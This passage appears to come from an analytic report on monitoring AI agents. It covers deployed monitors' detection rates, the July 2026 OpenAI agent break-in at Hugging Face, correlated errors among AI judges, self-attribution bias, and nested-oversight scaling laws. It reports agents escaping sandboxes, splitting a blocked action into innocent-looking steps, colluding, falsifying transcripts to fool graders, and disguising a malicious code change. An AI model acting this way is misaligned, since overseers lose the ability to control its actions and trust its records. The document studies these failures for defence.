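3. **What is missing.** The agent assumed that nobody needed customers without postcodes. No test covered the marketing column. The model left 1,910 steps out of what it showed her.
4. **A space for her own verdict.**
5. **The AI's verdict and its reasons**, which appear only after she has entered hers.

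The first item comes from the specification display, with which people caught the most wrong answers. The second was the only kind of help that clearly improved fact-checking. The third matters because participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study especially valued seeing the agent's assumptions and what it had failed to find. It also shows the engineer where her own check might be useful, which was where many of the programmers went wrong.

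Asking for her verdict before showing her the AI's is more speculative. Shi and colleagues suggest it based on earlier research on making people think before they see advice, but they haven't tested it on these tasks. It would at least give the company a record of how often she changes her mind and whether the change was for the better.

If her attention fades as the testers' did, she should take breaks and first read the passages that record the actions that could do the most damage. If each passage takes her 8.7 minutes, as each task did for people using the specification display, she could review five passages, instead of 15, in 45 minutes.

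## What have the monitoring systems now in use caught and missed?

OpenAI and Anthropic use AI models to monitor agents doing real work, including work for their own staff. Anthropic uses summaries of computer use to look for people who misuse Claude, but most of the systems below are meant to catch agents that go beyond what their users wanted. One of these systems monitors the boundary of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach.

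| System | What it reads | When it acts | Who gets the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents | The whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning | After the agent has acted | OpenAI's safety and security staff |
| OpenAI's monitor for a long-running model | The whole trajectory so far | During the run, which it can pause | The user |
| Anthropic's auto mode in Claude Code | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Before a riskier action | The agent, and the user after repeated blocks |
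| OpenAI's Auto-review in Codex | A shortened transcript without the private reasoning | Before an action that would cross the sandbox boundary | The agent or the user |
| OpenAI's security tools in July 2026 | Network and account activity | After something suspicious happens | Security staff on call |

The last row is ordinary security software, which doesn't read trajectories. But it raised the alarm when OpenAI's agents got out of control in July.

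### Tens of millions of coding sessions

OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents covers 99.9% of its staff's coding-agent traffic. As of March 2026, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. According to OpenAI results reported by SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories in its first five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert. Many of those came from OpenAI testers deliberately provoking bad behaviour. The problems it caught in real use included agents trying to get around restrictions or upload files to the public internet. No real conversation reached the top severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

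A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, so a small team can read all of them. If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert about once in 30,000 trajectories. But a low alert rate can mean either that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor rarely detects it when they do.

As evidence that the monitor notices misbehavior, OpenAI reports that it flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, plus others. This test is easier than it sounds because employees report what they happen to see, which is usually the obvious cases. Suppose agents misbehaved in 100 conversations and employees reported ten of them. A monitor that caught those ten and ten of the other 90 would match every employee report but detect only 20% of the cases. A random audit of unflagged conversations would be a better test.

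The 0.1% of traffic that the monitor doesn't cover could be another 30,000 trajectories. It comes mainly from custom and local setups, which may well be unlike anything the monitor covers. The monitor also reviews conversations after the agent has acted, so even a quick review can come too late to stop a deletion. A faster version might eventually check actions before agents take them.

### A monitor that can pause the run

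OpenAI built a monitor that can stop a run in progress, for use with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but the persistence that made this possible also caused trouble. In one test, it was told to post its results only on Slack, while the benchmark's public rules said to post them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and posted on GitHub.

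In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a security scanner blocked it. The model then got past the scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone, which is why checking single actions failed. It openly described what it was doing in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, so a monitor that read the whole record would have had ample evidence.

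After pausing access, OpenAI added such a monitor. It rereads the trajectory as it grows and checks for signs that the model is working around a limit set by the user or by a safety rule. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the run continues. The user usually knows the task best but also has the strongest wish to see it finished.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines belonging to its user and tried to get into those of other employees, for no good reason. In another, it tried to stop every program it had permission to stop on one machine, but the command timed out. That case seems to have been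 minor partly by luck, because if the database agent ran the same command on a live system and it worked, the company's invoicing would stop.

The replay is only weak evidence of how well the monitor works. OpenAI gave no detection rate or false positive rate. It couldn't reconstruct the original environments perfectly, and the model didn't always misbehave in the same way the second time. OpenAI had also built the safeguards in response to these failures, so the replay shows little about how they would handle unfamiliar ones. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in several weeks of renewed internal use, but it would also have seen none if the monitor had missed it.

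### Models that approve actions

Auto mode and Auto-review act earlier, because they decide whether to allow an action. Auto mode missed 17% of the real overreaching actions in Anthropic's test, partly because of how it makes those decisions.

Anthropic lets low-risk actions such as reading files or editing them inside the project through unchecked. The classifier checks the rest, using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages, which might sway the classifier toward a wrong decision, and the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic added both back, the classifier got worse at catching overreach. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

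In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated a vague instruction, or the user's earlier approval of a similar action, as permission for something much more drastic. For example, if the engineer tells her agent to tidy up after the migration, a classifier like this might treat that as permission to delete the old database.

Vague permissions also seem to explain a far worse result. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions (81%) that went beyond the user's permission. It also blocked 22 of 111 permitted actions. The 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real sessions, because the stress test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Unchecked file edits account for only some of the misses, since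 auto mode also missed 70% of the actions in the category that goes to the classifier. This is a single experiment, reported second-hand, but it suggests that a user's miss rate depends heavily on how clearly they say what the agent may touch.

Anthropic also tested the classifier on deliberate attacks, by having Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial ones into real coding runs. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. Across all the attacks, new and old, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

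Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment in which paid testers refused very few dangerous commands. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve manually may be doing riskier work. A model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions, so neither percentage is the rate for ordinary use.

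At Anthropic, auto mode has stopped some serious mistakes. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. In another, it tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In a third, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full control of the account. Anthropic chose these examples, so they show that auto mode can prevent serious damage, but not how often it does.

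*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. With this reviewer, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. The reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it gets. Human users of Claude Code approve 97% of theirs, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of inattention. In both cases, a high approval rate could come from a good reviewer or a lax one.

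The Codex reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's documentation, it typically receives the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, but not the agent's private reasoning, and it can look things up without changing anything. If the agent proposed to delete a table, the reviewer could check whether another copy existed. Anthropic's classifier often can't tell where the agent got a name or a number. Anthropic accepts this limitation because text withheld from the classifier can't mislead it.

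An outside company, Trajectory Labs, compared the two products on 72 prompt injection scenarios, in which text that the agent reads tries to redirect it. It ran each scenario ten times against each model:

| | Without the approval check | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models, auto mode | 0.09% of attacks succeeded | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic commissioned the test and presents it as evidence for auto mode, but it is better evidence that Auto-review works. The Claude models resisted almost every attack on their own, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review, so its current rate may be different.

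### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Most ran on an unreleased research model, and around 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

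For these evaluations, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its chain-of-thought monitors didn't run either. Leaving out the monitors is harder to justify, since a monitor that only alerts people doesn't lower a model's score unless someone acts on the alert.

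The job of noticing therefore fell to the security tools and to people. OpenAI's technical report describes several chances to do so:

| Date in 2026 | What people learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand what this meant |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
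| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | They shut the service down and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged odd use of internal accounts | Responders stopped the test and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

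Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to see warnings and to act on them. What happened on June 27 was a failure to act. The tool worked, and the responders found the cause and the message board, but the test continued. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage didn't realise how much the communication between agents mattered. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, but agents had started a new one by July 8.

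The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face on July 11, and the attack ended on July 13. The alert on July 19 was about a separate intrusion into OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face detected the attack, locked the agents out and announced it publicly before OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also ran Auto-review on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Both claims are plausible, because the agents discussed their actions so openly. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of these same behaviours, and it gave no false alarm rate. An alert would also have prevented the attack only if somebody had stopped the test, and nobody did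 on June 27.

OpenAI might have known where to look even without a better monitor. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. A company that can't review every run could start with long runs on tasks that no agent has finished. In the database job, the equivalent is a subgoal that keeps failing its check while the agent keeps trying.

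### Reading the record afterwards

The investigators then had the same problem as the engineer on a much larger scale. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens and a person needed 30 seconds for each 500-token step, reading them all would take about 43,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work.

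METR therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents found patterns and picked out passages for people to inspect. They also produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check. Even spot checks were slow, because the researchers often needed a lot of context to understand a single message.

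Some of the errors they caught were serious. One analysis agent left out a lot of data when making a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised a run in which an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description, but the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

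METR thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying about an attack involving copies of the same model, but couldn't rule this out.

The researchers did better at checking whether they had the right records. OpenAI's first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to leave out agents that had done something else. After METR raised the problem, OpenAI supplied a wider set covering agents that had used the main board. The researchers then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts, and estimated from the results that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

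The transcripts were not necessarily accurate. Many agents expected a grader to read them for signs of cheating and looked for ways to falsify them, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader and checked only the answer. METR found disguised actions in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot. More ambitious tampering might not have been visible, though METR would have expected to see some intermediate attempts.

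The two published accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions to the test, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that already had them.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at July 7 to 13. METR gives the official range as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all of its transcripts start on July 7 or later. The review did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

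### Changes since the summer

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For models in the Astra class, it requires monitoring for all tool use. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation when nobody answers the page.

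The 30-minute rule could matter more than a more accurate monitor would, because somebody now has to justify continuing after a severe alert. On June 27 the default was to continue unless somebody justified stopping. The rule is practical only if severe alerts are rare. The coding monitor raised none on real conversations in five months, but if they became as common as its moderate alerts, staff would have to consider a pause about seven times a day.

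Anthropic has made auto mode stricter while extending it to more people. The classifier now checks whether code is going to a public or private destination, and it should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Its published safety data covers only Claude Code, so error rates in the other apps could be quite different.

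OpenAI's approach depends on agents continuing to reveal their plans in their reasoning. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did so even when planning to deceive the grader. But newer models may be harder to monitor this way, as GPT-6.2 Astra was in some of OpenAI's tests. Auto mode never reads the reasoning, so a model gains no advantage there by hiding its plans. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary. A reasoning monitor can catch a harmful plan even when the actions look ordinary, while an action check can catch a dangerous command whatever the reasoning contains. An agent that exposes the customer table by accident has no harmful plan to reveal, so to catch it, a person or program would have to recognize the combined effect of its actions.

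## Who checks the AI that does the checking?

Most of the methods so far end with an AI model's verdict. Suppose a monitor clears last night's migration. To know how much to trust that verdict, the engineer needs the monitor's detection rate, and measuring it requires knowing which past runs were actually bad. She doesn't have time to read them all, so she has a second model label them. Now she needs to know how often the second model is wrong, and she could have a third model check its labels.

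The recursive trust problem arises when the evidence that one AI checker is reliable consists of another AI checker's verdicts. The second checker can make the first look better than it is if both tend to miss the same runs. Suppose 1,000 past runs were bad, the monitor caught 800 of them, and a second model, used to label the runs, recognises 900. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the monitor will have caught 80% of those 900, which is its true detection rate. But if the labelling model misses 80 of the 200 runs that the monitor missed, when chance alone would give 20, the monitor will seem to have caught 780 of the 900, or 87%, because the 80 bad runs that both models missed are left out of the calculation.

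An AI checker can pass a bad run because it lacks skill, shares the agent's blind spots, or favours the agent. For example, the agent wrongly reads the old dates in the American order, so it takes 3/4 as 4 March. A weak checker may be unable to work out which order is right. A stronger one could work it out, but it may misread the dates in the same way. A checker that favours the agent would notice the mistake and clear the run anyway. Switching to a more capable model helps with skill, but it may not reduce shared blind spots and could make favouritism harder to detect.

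### What shared errors cost

If two checkers miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the bad runs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of bad runs. If their misses are independent, the correlation $\rho$ between them is zero and both checkers miss 1% of bad runs. If $\rho$ is 0.5, both miss $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09$, or 5.5%. The second checker is there to catch the bad runs the first one misses. It still catches 90% of all bad runs, but only 45% of the ones the first misses.

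Simply counting how often two models agree would overstate their similarity, because accurate models often agree by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from unrelated models with the same accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time match on 82% of questions. If they match on 91% instead, $\kappa$ is 0.5, which is the case where both are wrong on 5.5% of questions. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two wrong answers as a match only if they are the same, and by using the probability each model gives to each option.

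One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend, and also that models that share a developer or base architecture err together more often. Both studies mainly used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a 2,000-step record of an agent's run.

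Newer models seem to follow the pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. For $n$ judges with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the votes carry about as much independent information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

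unrelated judges. That comes to 1.4 for the three frontier models. Ten judges built from older open models, with an average correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\bar\rho$, so no number of judges as alike as the three frontier models would be worth two independent ones.

Some of the measured similarity may come from mistakes in the answer key. If 4% of the labels were wrong, and each judge independently made true errors on another 4% of the pairs, the measured correlation would be about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation hardly changed. But they did this with the open models, which disagreed with the labels on more than a third of the pairs, and a few wrong labels affect the correlation much more when judges are nearly always right.

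Voting can do little about errors that models share. On legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

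A worse model can make a better second checker. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier and open models correlated at only 0.07, compared with 0.42 for frontier models from different companies. If the same correlations hold for missed harmful runs, and the engineer's monitor misses 10% of them, then adding a second frontier model that also misses 10% would leave 4.8% missed by both. Adding an open model that misses 34% would leave 4.4%. But if the open model is also wrong about 34% of harmless runs, it would raise more flags than she could review, so she could use it only for a few high-stakes jobs.

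Another kind of model may still make many of the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different type of judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Disagreement among the human raters who supplied the labels may again explain part of this overlap.

### Going easy on its own work

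Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own answers above other models' answers. This preference is sometimes justified, because a strong model's answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of the preference was justified. But models also favoured their own wrong answers, especially on questions they were bad at. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) suggests that familiarity is the cause, since judges gave higher marks to text they found predictable, whether or not they had written it.

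Much of judges' apparent preference for their own answers may be confusion. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that can't answer a question will also struggle to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote it. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge still preferred it. On reading questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35% chance of winning, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On general requests, Gemma 2 9B gave its own wrong answers a 43.5% chance, 23 points more than it gave other models'. About half of the earlier findings they retested stayed statistically significant. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, also looked for judges favouring their own model family and found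 no strong pattern, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone.

Choosing a judge from another company doesn't remove the problem, because judges also favour models that resemble them. In a test by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. Yet the small Qwen model had scored lower than the Llama model on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 41% against 51%. Across nine judges, models whose mistakes were more like the judge's got higher marks, even after the team allowed for accuracy.

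For agents, a more worrying bias appears when a model judges an action it has just taken. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code patches or use tools, then rate the result either in the same conversation or in a new one that presented the action as work to assess. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve a patch that had followed malicious instructions when asked in the same conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

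Models were lenient because the action appeared in their own earlier output. Telling a model "you wrote this" in a new conversation made little difference, and giving models more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the leniency. For ordinary code, ratings in a new conversation separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when a follow-up message asked for the ratings, and to 0.89 when models rated patches in the same response that produced them.

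A company could easily overlook this, because the monitor would have passed a test on a fixed collection of other models' work. When a model rated another model's patches in either of these formats, the AUROC was back at 0.99. If the engineer ends the night by asking the agent whether it did anything risky, she is using the follow-up format and may get too lenient an answer. The remedy is easy, since she can copy the record into a new conversation and ask there.

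Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks, so nobody knows how large the effect is after 2,000 steps. Their result also complicates the search for scheming, because a monitor can protect copies of itself without planning to. Its leniency is therefore weak evidence about its motives.

### The same model with the source files open

A model would gain nothing by checking its own work if it had exactly the same blind spots while checking as while working. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VERIHARNESS* on tasks such as writing financial reports, filling in spreadsheets and changing code. The same model does the work and checks it. It never sees the right answers or the grading rules, but it can open the source files and run calculations on them.

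The model attempts each task ten times. The checking then has four stages:

1. A disagreement resolver finds claims on which the attempts differ and looks for evidence that settles them.
2. A consensus challenger works separately on claims that all the attempts share. It thinks of ways each one could be wrong, tests them, and looks for requirements that every attempt overlooked.
3. A new copy of the model reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and lists the changes that the evidence supports.
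4. The model makes those changes and delivers the result with a record of each claim, check, piece of evidence and verdict.

In the paper's example, three attempts report a company's 2025 revenue. Two give $100 million, from a draft report, and the third gives $120 million, from the final one. The resolver establishes that the final report replaced the draft. The challenger then finds that the currency is euros, although all three answers are in dollars. A majority vote would have got both the amount and the currency wrong.

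Errors of this kind are common. On a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, 34% of the values on which all ten of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts agreed were wrong. Where the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time. The table gives average scores across five benchmarks:

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
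| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote of ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Checking and revision with file access, but without the four-stage procedure | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |

VeriHarness scores about six points higher than a single attempt, and a little over half of that gain comes from access to the files. So a model can find some of its own mistakes if it has something to check its work against. The gain is still modest, since the final scores show that plenty of errors remain.

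Mistakes that all ten attempts shared were the hardest to fix. When VeriHarness could choose among the attempts but not revise them, it gained 6.1 points on tasks where the answers differed and 0.6 where they were all the same. The challenger never rejected a correct shared claim. But in about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had checked an earlier, correct result and stopped before the step that went wrong. In the database job, for example, it might recount the customers, get 250,000, and never look at the blank marketing column.

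Zhang and colleagues improved the checker by letting the model write itself new checking instructions after seeing where it had failed on practice tasks. On two benchmarks, it learned not to treat a recalculation that matched the attempts as confirmation. But it needed an outside source of truth to find its blind spots, in this case the benchmarks' graders, which had the right answers.

These results concern skill and shared blind spots. They provide almost no evidence about favouritism, because nothing in the tasks gave the model a reason to hide its errors. VeriHarness also lets the model decide what to check and how to interpret what it finds, so a model that favoured an agent could avoid the checks most likely to expose the agent's mistakes. The written record would make some dishonesty risky, because a program or a person can rerun a check the model claims to have made, but it is much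 less useful for noticing checks the model chose to skip.

The method is also expensive for long jobs. The team's roughly 26,000 attempts cost over $100,000, or about $4 each. That is cheap for a spreadsheet, but ten attempts at the migration would need ten copies of the database. The engineer could still give one night's run to a consensus challenger, which needs only the finished work and the source data.

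### The dispute over OpenAI's monitor

When OpenAI announced that one of its strongest models was monitoring its internal coding agents, critics mainly questioned the monitor's motives. They asked why anyone would trust a model to report on itself, since it might keep quiet if it began to scheme.

Marcus Williams, who wrote the announcement, agreed that OpenAI has to watch for collusion and measure it, but he thought it made sense on balance to use the most powerful models as the main monitors. He said that several monitors, including older models, review every run. He also argued that the main fault OpenAI sees in its agents is an obsession with completing the task, which is different from wanting to help other copies of the model.

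This is a reasonable defence for now. A model that focuses single-mindedly on its task might be a thorough monitor, because its task is then to find problems. METR also caught no analysis agent lying to protect its copies after the Hugging Face attack, which mildly supports the defence. But in that attack, hundreds of agents worked together without permission, apparently for the sake of a test, so models can cooperate in unwanted ways even without a long-term plan.

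The older models are the more important part of the reply. If the strongest monitor deliberately passed every bad run, the system could catch only what the older models catch by themselves. They would probably catch a smaller share of bad runs when a stronger agent was trying to avoid notice than they do of ordinary bad runs, because they are less skilled. They also come from the same company as the strongest monitor, so they may miss some of the same problems. OpenAI would therefore need to test the older monitors with the strongest one switched off.

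Williams expects the monitors to notice an agent planning to evade them, because the agents reveal so much in their reasoning. That argument gets weaker if newer models reveal less.

### A chain of overseers

Another response is nested oversight, in which a weak but trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger model is trusted to oversee an even stronger one, and so on. People would only need to vouch for the weakest model in the chain.

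Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work. They treat each link as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to defeat oversight, and they score both with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the guard's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the guard wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

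so a guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. A model has a separate rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues assume that this rating stays flat while the model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line with its general ability, and levels off once it has mastered the game. They take general ability from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

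A chain with $n$ links splits the gap in general ability into $n$ equal parts, and the guard has to win every game:

$$p_{\text{chain}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Adding links makes each game easier for the guard, but it also adds games the guard could lose. Suppose general ability counts equally in both roles and the total gap is 400 points. If guard and opponent have even chances when they are equally able, one link succeeds 9% of the time and two succeed 6%. If the game gives the guard a 600-point advantage at equal ability, one link succeeds 76% of the time, two succeed 83% and four succeed 80%. A chain therefore helps only if the game favours the guard, and even then too many links lower the chance of success.

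The team fitted these ratings to four games between language models. The last column gives the estimated success rate with the best number of links, when the final opponent is 400 points above the first guard:

| Game | The guard's task | As models get stronger | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one secret enemy among them | Both improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
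| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | Both improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a company in a simulated story | Guards improve, escapers barely do | 9.4% |

Debate looks best by far, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

These percentages are calculated from the fitted lines. Engels and colleagues played each game as a single link and never ran a chain. The games were also simple. The hidden functions were often obvious to people, and stronger attackers were more likely to write ones that worked but no better at hiding them. The models played villains because they were prompted to, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping.

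The calculation may be too pessimistic in one way, because it gives the guard a single chance at each link, while a real agent that misbehaves repeatedly gives its overseer many. An overseer that catches each attempt only 10% of the time would catch at least one of ten independent attempts 65% of the time, and one catch might be enough for people to step in.

More importantly, the calculation is too optimistic because it treats a model as trustworthy once the guard below it has won, and then puts that model in charge of the next one. But finding a hidden function in one program doesn't make the model that wrote it honest. Somebody would have to use the discovery to retrain the model and then establish that the retraining had worked, which brings back the original problem at every link in the chain. The chain is therefore useful for thinking about gaps in ability, but it assumes away the question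 of the models' motives.

### What can end the regress

The chain of AIs checking AIs can stop wherever the engineer can settle a claim without relying on another model's judgment. The simplest way is to use evidence from the environment. If the old table has 250,000 customers and the new one has 247,000, that discrepancy doesn't depend on the checker's skill or goals. Someone still has to decide what to count, and the engineer has to collect the evidence by a route the agent can't alter, or the agent could fake the count.

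A proof gives more assurance because its correctness doesn't depend on whether the model that wrote it is honest. A proof checker, which is a fairly small program, compares each step with fixed rules. The engineer still has to decide whether the proof covers the right thing, and few parts of a migration have a proof. Prover-estimator debate is meant to give similar guarantees for claims that depend on human judgment, but they hold only when the argument is stable.

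Dissimilar checkers reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. How much they help depends on how different their errors are, and brand names are a poor guide to that. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring this difference on a small set of examples with trusted labels, but this still requires a trusted source for the labels.

A company can test its AI monitor on bad runs it stages itself, because it already knows the right verdict for those. If it plants 100 and the monitor flags 90, the monitor's detection rate on cases of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. If one real run in 10,000 is bad, finding 100 bad ones by random audit would mean reading about a million runs.

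The economist David Rahman showed in "But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?" (2012) that the same idea can keep a self-interested monitor honest. In his model, watching a worker takes effort, and nobody else can see what the monitor observes. If the worker always works, the monitor can report that all is well without looking, and then the worker can stop working. Rahman's solution is to secretly tell the worker to shirk from time to time, and to pay the monitor according to whether the report matches the instruction.

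For example, suppose the worker gets an instruction to shirk 1% of the time. The company could pay the monitor like this:

| The monitor reports | The worker's instruction was to work | The worker's instruction was to shirk |
|---|---|---|
| Working | $10.10 | $0 |
| Shirking | $0 | $1,000 |

A monitor who always gives the same report without looking earns $10 on average, whichever report he chooses. One who looks and reports the truth earns $20, so looking is worthwhile if the effort costs him less than $10. The worker's pay also depends on the report matching the instruction, which gives him a reason to work when told to. The scheme requires some deliberate shirking, but the company can make it rare by raising the reward for catching it.

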